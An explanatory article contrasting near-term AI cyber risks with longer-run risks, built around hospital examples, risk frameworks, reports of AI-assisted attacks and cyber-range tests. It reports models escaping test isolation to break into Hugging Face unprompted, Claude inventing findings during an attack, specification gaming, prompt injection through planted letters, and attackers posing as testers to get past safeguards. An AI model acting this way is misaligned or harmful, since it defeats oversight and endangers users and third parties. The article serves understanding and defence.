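# Long-term risks of widespread AI deployment compared with near-term cyber risks

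## What do "near-term" and "long-term" mean in discussions of AI risk?

Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) often divide its risks into near-term and long-term. Near-term risks usually include harms that AI already causes, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biased decisions. Long-term risks usually include harms that might come from far more capable AI, or from a society's growing reliance on it. Neither term has an agreed definition, and people debating which risks deserve attention sometimes use the same term for different things.

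Two imaginary hospitals show the contrast. At one, a criminal uses an AI model to help him break into the network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. Surgeons cancel operations that afternoon and ambulances go elsewhere. The harm is deliberate, and everyone in the building knows about it within hours. At the other, managers bring in AI to read scans, and later to plan operating lists and check prescriptions, and it does these jobs well. Ten years later, most of the radiologists who could read a scan unaided have retired, the younger staff never learned the paper procedures, and the managers have let the old software lapse. Then the AI service goes down for a week and the hospital has to close, although there was no attacker and no single decision along the way looked reckless.

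The break-in is a near-term risk on almost any definition. The slow loss of ability is harder to classify, because today's AI is enough to cause it but the damage takes a decade.

### Kinds of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, provides a common vocabulary. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. General-purpose AI is different from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The report groups risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

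Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using AI to cause harm. The criminal at the hospital is one example. Others are scams, political manipulation and attempts to get help with biological or chemical weapons. The AI may be working exactly as designed.

A malfunction occurs when an AI system causes harm that neither its maker nor its user intended. Bengio and colleagues include two very unequal problems in this category. The first is everyday unreliability, such as invented facts, faulty computer code and bad advice. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

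Misalignment is a malfunction in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not want. For example, a hospital scheduling system trained to shorten the waiting list might learn to remove patients from the list instead of finding them appointments. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this specification gaming, meaning that the system satisfies its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. A system's "aims" here are the outcomes its behaviour consistently produces, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness.

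Systemic risk is harm that comes from how widely people use AI and how systems depend on one another. The hospital that had to close is an example, even though its AI may never have made a serious mistake. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. They call the society-wide form of this process "passive loss of control", in which over-reliance on AI for important decisions undermines human control without any system rebelling. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the large-scale dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. A powerful model with few users could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act but not in the sense Bengio and colleagues use.

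*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind (2025), sorts risks into four groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. An example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper separates the groups because each calls for different protections, but it warns that real cases mix them, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

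This kind of overlap seems normal. Grey and Segerie cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit into a single category.

The categories also don't indicate whether a risk is near-term or long-term. Misuse covers both scams that criminals run today and the AI-assisted weapons that governments fear. Malfunction ranges from false answers by today's chatbots to a lasting loss of control, which has not happened.

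### Models, agents and infrastructure

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is one or more models plus the other parts people need to use them, such as a chat window. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a frontier model of 2024 is no longer one in 2026.

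Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs improve. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and anyone can then download and run what is called an open-weight model. Researchers and smaller companies benefit considerably from such models. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. A decision to release one today can therefore have long-term effects, because attackers can use the model for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

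An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. It typically combines a language model with additional software, called scaffolding, that lets the model search the web, run programs or edit files. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, and the more it plans, adapts and acts without help. A chatbot that advises a human hacker is low on that scale, and a system that carries out the whole intrusion is much higher. This difference matters for assigning responsibility, because a person using the chatbot still chooses each step, while a person using the agent may have chosen only the goal.

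Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, health care and finance. Many of these services run on operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. At a water company, the computer that opens the valves is operational technology, while the billing software is ordinary office computing. A billing failure delays bills, but a valve error can cut off or contaminate the supply. An intruder or a faulty AI recommendation could cause the same harm to the people who drink the water, but preventing each requires very different measures.

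### What the two labels mix together

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), published several years before AI agents became common, the philosopher Carina Prunkl and the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone compared the definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" then in use. They found that writers were combining four separate matters: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity.

Capabilities concern whether the harm comes from current AI or only from much more advanced systems. Impacts concern when the effects on society occur and how long they last. Certainty concerns how well people understand the harm and how much they are speculating. Extremity concerns the scale of the harm, and in particular whether to give priority to harms that could be very large. A risk can fall anywhere along each of these four spectrums.

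A single author can define "near-term" by date and "long-term" by capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a 2017 guide by Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, which defines near-term issues as those that society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. A harm that today's AI will cause in fifteen years fits neither definition.

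Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers who sort everything into present problems and far-future machines may neglect the long-run effects of systems already in use. They focused most of their own work on the medium- to long-term impacts of near- to medium-term capabilities because others had given these less attention. They also argued for studying what whole sectors might look like in five to ten years if current trends in deployment continue. The hospital whose staff forget how to work without AI is a problem of this sort, and it doesn't fit obviously into either the near-term or the long-term category.

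Certainty and extremity do not refer directly to time. Prunkl and Whittlestone see them as reasons for caring about one set of issues over another. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a well-known argument for certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", a problem he thought nobody could work on productively because nobody has set foot on the planet. Shah and colleagues argue instead that preparation for severe harms has to begin before the evidence is clear, because people cannot wait to observe a disaster of that size before deciding how to prevent it.

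Grey and Segerie give a rough scale for how extreme a harm is. The low end covers individual and local harms, such as a wrongly refused loan or a regional power cut. They use "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They list cyberattacks on a nation's financial systems or critical infrastructure among possible catastrophes, although a crisis in one country would often fall short of their population threshold.

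Probability and size are usually combined by multiplying them to get an expected loss. A ten per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing $1 billion both give an expected loss of $100,000 a year. But a hospital may be able to estimate the first probability from past attacks, while it may have no records from which to estimate the second. Much of the disagreement over how to weigh likely harms against extreme ones is about how to act on a probability that is so hard to estimate.

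The table places four risks on the four dimensions. The placements involve judgement, and some people would change them, particularly in the last row.

| Risk | AI capability needed | When the harm appears | Certainty | Possible extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to break into a hospital | Present systems | Within hours or days | High that criminals use AI this way; lower on how much it helps them | Usually local, sometimes fatal |
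| A hospital becomes unable to work without AI | Present systems | After years of use | Moderate: clear mechanism, early evidence | One hospital or a whole health service |
| Biased hiring and lending software entrenches inequality | Present systems | At once for an applicant, over decades for a society | High for the bias, low for its lasting effect | Limited for most individuals, large in total |
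| People lose control of AI far more capable than today's | Much more advanced systems | Unknown | Low, and experts disagree | Up to human extinction |

Three of these risks require only present AI systems, and two of those three could do much of their harm years from now. The biased software is especially hard to label, because it counts as near-term if "near-term" means "current AI" and as long-term if "long-term" means "lasting consequences." Prunkl and Whittlestone found both definitions in the literature.

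They also give an example of two people talking past each other in this way. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon. Bostrom's claim was about the size of the danger and the value of preparing for it.

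### Why the calendar is a poor guide in 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of human control but were improving in relevant areas. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing the company's cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the United Nations General Assembly, found in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps.

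The February judgement may still hold as worded, because people stopped the activity and so had a way to regain control. But discussions of AI risk had long treated AI agents breaking into an outside organisation without instructions to do so as a distant possibility. That has now happened, while the more extreme parts of the scenario have not. "Long-term" had been used as one label for a series of events that can occur years apart. The panel's brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns against taking that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

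Even after the incident, experts disagree about how to classify it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as mainly a failure of model alignment. They see the incident as a familiar question of company liability that requires no theory of runaway machines. The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, because the panel also names neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. A model's unwanted aim and a badly secured test environment can both cause the same break-in.

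Dates also mislead when harm builds up slowly. The hospital's crisis comes in year ten, but its managers could have prevented it most cheaply in year two, while the staff still had their old skills. They needed to preserve fallback capacity, which is the staff, skills and equipment required to run a service when its AI is unavailable. By year ten they may face lock-in, when replacing a technology has become too slow or costly to be practical. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

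The following sections therefore use "near-term cyber risk" to mean harm from people using present AI systems to attack computers, or from attacks on those AI systems. "Longer-run risk" means harm that grows as AI becomes more capable or more widely deployed, or as people depend on it more. Such harm may take years to appear, but some already has. For example, an agent has already broken into a company's systems without instructions, and this counts as a longer-run risk because the danger grows as agents become more capable and more common. Correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, also counts, because the danger grows as more organisations rely on the same few AI suppliers.

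A single disaster can involve both near-term and long-term risks. If a criminal disables the AI at a hospital that has kept its fallback capacity, doctors go back to slower methods for a few days. A hospital that has lost that capacity closes for weeks. The attack is a near-term cyber risk in both cases, but the long closure results from earlier years of dependence on AI.

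## How does AI change cyberattacks now?

AI models can now do much of the work of holding a hospital to ransom. A criminal has to pick a hospital, find a weak point in its defences, get in, learn his way around the network and take control of something the hospital cannot do without. Until recently each of these steps needed a skilled person, and the shortage of skilled people limited how many attacks a group could run.

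The methods of attack have changed far less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of the company's Claude models, mostly describes stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched equipment. The investigators found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, but AI had made the labour cheaper and faster. A person chose the goal in each case, unlike in July's break-in at Hugging Face.

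### The stages of an attack

An attacker choosing a target wants to know which of an organisation's computers face the internet, who works there and whether it could pay a ransom. AI agents can collect this from public sources about many organisations at once. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI to build its target lists and scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. Less expensive research matters most to organisations that were once too small to be worth attacking. A rural clinic is fairly safe if an attack takes a week of a skilled intruder's time and that week costs more than the clinic could ever pay, but it loses that protection if an hour of computing can replace the week.

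Attackers can look for security mistakes, such as a password left in a public file. One French-speaking criminal ran an automated search of 1.8 million mobile apps for credentials that developers had accidentally left inside. Attackers can also look for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, which used to require specialists. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set AI agents to examine network equipment around the clock, and the agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month.

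Attackers still usually get in by stealing a password or deceiving an employee. AI can write the deceptive messages, set up the fake websites behind them and watch for the first victim to respond. The Russian-linked group also automated its response to being detected. Its agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malicious software, and rewrote it until the products no longer did. Defenders have long made attackers' work harder by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic argues that AI could now shift that extra work back onto defenders.

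Spreading means moving from the first computer to the ones the intruder wants to reach. Every network is different, so intruders used to need time and experience to understand a new one. Anthropic describes criminals who left this to AI, often without understanding the victim's systems themselves. Anthropic suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud computing in roughly three hours. After breaching a software supplier, another member of the group took login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

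At the last stage, the attacker steals or breaks something. AI helps a thief sort through more data than any person could read. In the spring of 2026, a political hacker working alone targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The hacker then built a service that let people search by name for individuals linked to a political movement. Anthropic's cases involve much more theft than disruption. Intruders at an energy company said they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

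People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. Anthropic warns against treating an AI's autonomy as a measure of damage, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### The race between finding a flaw and fixing it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that attackers can use, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a correction, called a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before any patch exists, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

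A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so customers need to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. Attackers need only one working exploit, while each customer has to hear about the patch, check that it won't break anything, find a time to restart the machines and install it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that attackers took an average of 63 days after a patch's release to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI agents could do this kind of work, so AI is speeding up an existing trend.

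Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch. When attackers needed 63 days to exploit a flaw, the hospital usually patched it first. When they need five, the hospital is exposed for 25 days, and if AI cuts their time to one day, the exposure grows only to 29. Slow organisations have therefore already suffered most of the harm from faster exploits, and AI endangers them mainly by letting more people exploit more flaws. The extra speed matters more to an organisation that patches in three days, because it would usually have patched before attackers struck in 2023 but would not if they needed only one day.

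AI can also help attackers develop exploits for flaws that defenders don't yet know about. In May 2026 Google announced, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

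Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and write patches, but AI does much less to help them install patches faster. This is a particular problem for owners of old equipment. A hospital scanner or water pump controller may run for twenty years, long after its maker has stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. Even if a patch exists, installing it may mean halting a service that people need. A flaw that AI finds in such a machine can remain unpatched until the owner replaces the machine.

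The owner of an obscure old system can still protect it, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or strictly limiting which other computers can reach it. But its rarity protects it less than before. Few attackers used to bother learning how such a system worked, and Anthropic's investigators say AI now makes unusual configurations easy to understand.

### Attacks on AI systems

AI systems can also be attacked. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Language models are vulnerable because they receive their instructions and the material they are working on as a single run of text, and they have no completely reliable way to distinguish a user's command from one inside a document.

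If a hospital uses an AI agent to summarise letters from other clinics, somebody could send in a letter containing an instruction to email the patient list to an outside address. A clerk would find this bizarre and ask a colleague, but the agent might obey. An agent that can only write summaries would then produce a bad summary, but one that can also open records and send email would cause a data breach, even though no employee clicked on anything or gave away a password.

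Criminals already use the method. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the credentials it held, including the company's keys to several AI providers' models. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with similar techniques, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach that model failed.

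A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. The political hacker with 42 targets worked for a month using only stolen keys. Developers train their models to resist injected instructions, which makes injection attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. Organisations are safer if they assume that some will succeed and limit what each agent can open, send or change.

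### What criminals and states have done

The best-known case dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they were security professionals doing legitimate tests, then used it against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, with people making decisions at a handful of points. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

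Ten months later, in September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Russian-linked group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The Chinese-speaking group with the undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations.

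Google's researchers published similar findings on 8 September in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to CyberInsider, they drew on Mandiant's investigations of real break-ins as well as evidence from Google's own AI products. One criminal took over an organisation's cloud computing and used it to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the operation took under six hours and stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

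These reports are good evidence that such attacks happen, but not of how common they are. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. An earlier Anthropic study was broader, covering 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 per cent of these accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malicious software. But the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught using its own models. It can't show what share of all attackers use AI, or how many of the 832 would have managed without it.

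Official loss figures do not show how much AI has added to cybercrime either. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, a third more than in 2023, but that total does not separate crimes that used AI from those that did not. About 83 per cent of the losses came from fraud, much of which involves no break-in, and many attacks go unreported.

### What models have done in tests

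Researchers can measure AI's abilities more precisely in a laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives them hacking tasks and compares the results with the time a human expert would need. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long an expert would take. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

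In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI could not say by how much, because they succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and for most of its tasks the human times were estimated by experts rather than measured.

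AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a series of steps. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, with the model starting from a foothold inside the network. In results AISI published in May, a version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

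AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the latest result, dated 1 December, on a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told all organisations that progress in frontier models had changed the risks they face.

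AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not get the same performance. Real networks also vary widely. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that in its tests the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This is compatible with AISI's result, since a network can have stronger controls than a weakly defended one without being fully hardened.

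In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. The criminals and spies in the report used weaker models, so the damage on record comes mostly from models that were already behind the best available. If attackers get something close to today's best, they will probably be able to do more than the record so far shows.

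### What still limits attackers

Most of the attacks described so far were quick, but in February 2024 American security agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis or war. It stole little that it could sell, and it mostly used real accounts and tools already on the victims' machines, which made its activity look like routine administration.

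Speed is not much use in a campaign like this, because every unnecessary action gives defenders another chance to notice, and a single careless one can waste years of work. Waiting is easy to automate, and the Russian-linked group already used scheduled programs to renew its stolen access without human involvement. Secrecy seems harder to automate. Irregular found a sharp overall increase in GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability, but the model scored 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor. So far, AI has been more useful to thieves who can succeed even if they are noticed as they leave than to saboteurs who have to stay hidden.

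Companies that provide commercial models can also watch for suspicious activity and close attackers' accounts, as Anthropic did in its cases. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, points out in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that traditional networks of hijacked computers had no such point of control. An attacker can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model, but then has to pay for the computing.

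This control is useful, but attackers can get around it. Stolen keys let them hide among legitimate customers, and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, has seen some switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the most capable closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Blocking attackers from a frontier model therefore seems to delay them by only months.

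Computing also costs little in an attack on a single network. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one full-length run on an AISI range cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with the leading open model and $1.19 with a cheaper one. Those are prices per attempt, not per success, and the ranges had no active defenders. Cost is a more serious obstacle to very large-scale attacks, which would need thousands of agents running for weeks.

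Defenders benefit from the same tools. When AISI used several frontier models to search a copy of its own systems, every model found weaknesses worth fixing. Defenders have the advantage of searching openly and with full access to their own code, and software makers can look for flaws before they release a product. But an attacker may need only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all the serious ones. AI probably favours defenders wherever someone is available to make the repairs, although a small water company with one IT employee might find more weaknesses than it can fix.

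### The "limited window" letter

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports that banks, insurers and security firms also signed.

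Defenders might have a temporary advantage because developers can give vetted security teams access to capabilities they withhold from the public. Those teams can then fix old weaknesses before attackers have tools of similar strength. Based on AISI's estimate for open-weight models, this lead might last about half a year.

The signatories asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency second only to its critical operations, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes work. They asked organisations that can't patch a system without disrupting an essential service to add other protections and test them. They asked security companies to give infrastructure operators hands-on help, and to judge progress by how many organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks. They asked governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff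 or money, widen defenders' access to capable AI and impose consequences on attackers. Their requests to AI companies included funding and training for poorer defenders, and ways to trace an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.

Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products and would profit from this programme. That doesn't make the warning wrong, and measurements by AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, support it. But the letter contains no sums of money, no deadlines, and no request that AI companies delay releasing more capable models.

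The timetable also suits some defenders much better than others. A software company can fix its own code in days and send the correction to millions of customers. A hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner may need a year to get the money for a new one and longer to install it. By then, attackers could have open models as capable as the ones defenders are using now. In the next few months, the hospital can more realistically isolate the scanner and rehearse treating patients without it.

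## Why do people discuss long-run safety and present-day misuse so differently?

Suppose the hospital with the fifteen-year-old scanner asks two specialists for advice. A security consultant works out how an intruder could reach the scanner and recommends disconnecting it from the internet by Friday. An AI safety researcher asks how many of the hospital's decisions AI will make in ten years, and whether any of the staff will still be able to overrule it. Both responses are sensible, but each specialist may suspect the other of missing the real danger.

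### Two jobs with similar names

People discuss long-run safety and present-day misuse differently partly because specialists don't agree on where to draw the line between "safety" and "security". Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety work protects a system's surroundings from the system, and security work does the reverse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent, so that safety concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate attacks. The two definitions usually agree, but they classify misuse differently. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing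 malicious software, Khlaaf would call it a safety problem because the harm flows outwards from the system, while Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem because the criminal intended the harm.

AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, or getting a system to do what people want. Khlaaf objects that safety engineers mean something different. A self-driving car may do what its designers intended, such as moving into the correct lane before a turn, and still force another driver to brake hard. A safety engineer would write a separate rule against that.

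In *Secure What Is Already Here*, the security specialist Rob T. Lee (2026) compares AI to a teenager learning to drive. AI safety teaches the teenager the rules of the road, while cybersecurity makes sure the seatbelts and brakes work. Lee argues that a model's escape from a test environment is "an incident to investigate, not a personality quirk to study". He was writing in September, just after three researchers had briefed American senators on the dangers of AI, and he complained that none of the three had made a career in cybersecurity or investigating break-ins.

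Investigators can establish what the model did, when, and what the clean-up cost. But they can't tell from a timeline alone whether the same training would make the next model do it again, so somebody does have to study the quirk. Lee's driving comparison also omits the biggest worry of many safety researchers, that the teenager might pass the test without learning what the instructor meant to teach.

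Lee admits that both sides, himself included, struggle to describe each other. He doubts, for example, that people who give AI a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade really believe it, because none of them seem to be cashing in their retirement savings. But someone who accepts that figure still has reason to keep their savings, because they have a 90 per cent chance of needing a pension.

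AI researchers have made similar mistakes about security. In cybersecurity, a red-team exercise is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. Khlaaf notes that AI developers adopted the term for prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful text. Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of attacks on AI.

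### Five differences

Security teams assume an opponent who will look for the weakest point. If the hospital's AI prescription checker failed on one odd combination of drug names that turns up by chance in one prescription in a million, then at 1,000 prescriptions a day the failure would happen about once every three years. An attacker who knew the combination could cause it at any time. Qi and colleagues use the same one-in-a-million figure to explain why the two fields use different mathematics. People who study accidents try to reduce the average loss across the situations a system is likely to encounter, while people who study attacks try to reduce the largest loss an opponent could cause.

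A protection that works against accidents may not work against a deliberate attack. Lin and colleagues give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to see whether noise has corrupted the message. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the calculation has to depend on a secret key.

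Many longer-run risks involve no human attacker. For example, hospital staff could slowly forget how to work without AI. Misalignment is harder to classify, because a system with an unwanted aim might get around its controls much as an intruder would. Safety researchers who worry about this have started to think more like security teams.

Security specialists can also count past cases. In 2016 attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and video recorders, to disable a company that directed much of the internet's traffic, making Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day. There are even some figures for July's break-in at Hugging Face. Lee reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on AI use over six days to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI estimated that its own clean-up took three million hours of processor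 time, which would have cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Cyberattacks have left a record to study, but no such record exists for a permanent loss of control over AI. Still, past attacks are a limited guide to future ones, because attackers change their methods once defenders learn them. Qi and colleagues think that past data predict ordinary accidents better than attacks. On that view, a hospital can forecast how often its AI will misread a scan more confidently than it can forecast next year's break-ins to its computer systems.

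People also tend to discover failures sooner with cyber risks than with long-run ones. A hospital usually learns that its defences have failed when it receives a ransom note, although spies may stay hidden for years, as Volt Typhoon did. Security researchers find weaknesses faster by attacking one another's defences, and one successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence. A hospital that keeps paper procedures as a backup for an AI service may not discover that nobody can follow them until the service goes down. Developers have a similar problem with alignment, because a training method can seem to work in every test and fail only after people have given the model more authority than it had in the tests.

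People can usually rebuild after an ordinary cyberattack. A hospital can restore its records from a backup and reopen, although it can't undo the theft of its data or the death of a patient during the outage. After extinction, nobody would be left to rebuild. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's survival, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly. People could not then rely on trial and error, which is how most industries became safe.

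Finally, different people can act on each risk. The hospital's technicians can isolate a scanner this week. Its managers can also preserve fallback capacity, but they have no say in how an AI company trains its next model. That decision belongs to a few companies and the governments that regulate them.

Even when the technology is familiar, neither field may take responsibility for a risk. American makers of medical devices already had to follow rules on managing safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to get them to consider cyberattacks. Qi and colleagues describe a similar gap in American liability law. A company that releases a model with no safeguards might be liable for the resulting harm, but if a user breaks through reasonable safeguards, a court may decide that the company did not cause the harm.

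### What each side accepts as proof

A security team usually wants to see an attack path, the steps a particular attacker could take to reach something valuable. According to Lin and colleagues, the team looks for an asset worth attacking, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability that adversary can use. This approach is useful when a team has more warnings than it has time to investigate. If nobody can say who would attack a scanner or how they would reach it, the team puts the scanner at the bottom of its list.

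The same test would exclude the hospital's slow loss of skill, because there is an asset but no adversary, and the weakness doesn't exist yet. A safety researcher would ask what happens if a trend continues. Suppose radiologists read every scan unaided this year, half the scans next year and a quarter the year after. At that rate, new radiologists will soon get almost no practice at reading scans unaided. For this reason, Khlaaf argues that security methods are a poor way to find the harms a system might cause, and that an attack should count as one hazard within a broader safety assessment.

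Long-term forecasts that extend a current trend can fail because trends often stop. For example, a hospital that notices its staff losing skills through reliance on AI might start rotating them through unaided work. Such a forecast is much more convincing if it explains what keeps the trend going and what would show that it had ended. A demonstrated attack path doesn't depend on a trend continuing, because someone has already followed it to the end.

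In practice, both groups use both kinds of evidence. AISI's estimate that AI hacking ability doubles every few months is an argument from a trend, and security agencies take it seriously. Lee applies the security standard to a prediction when he asks who would pay for the computing that a self-directing network of AI agents would need.

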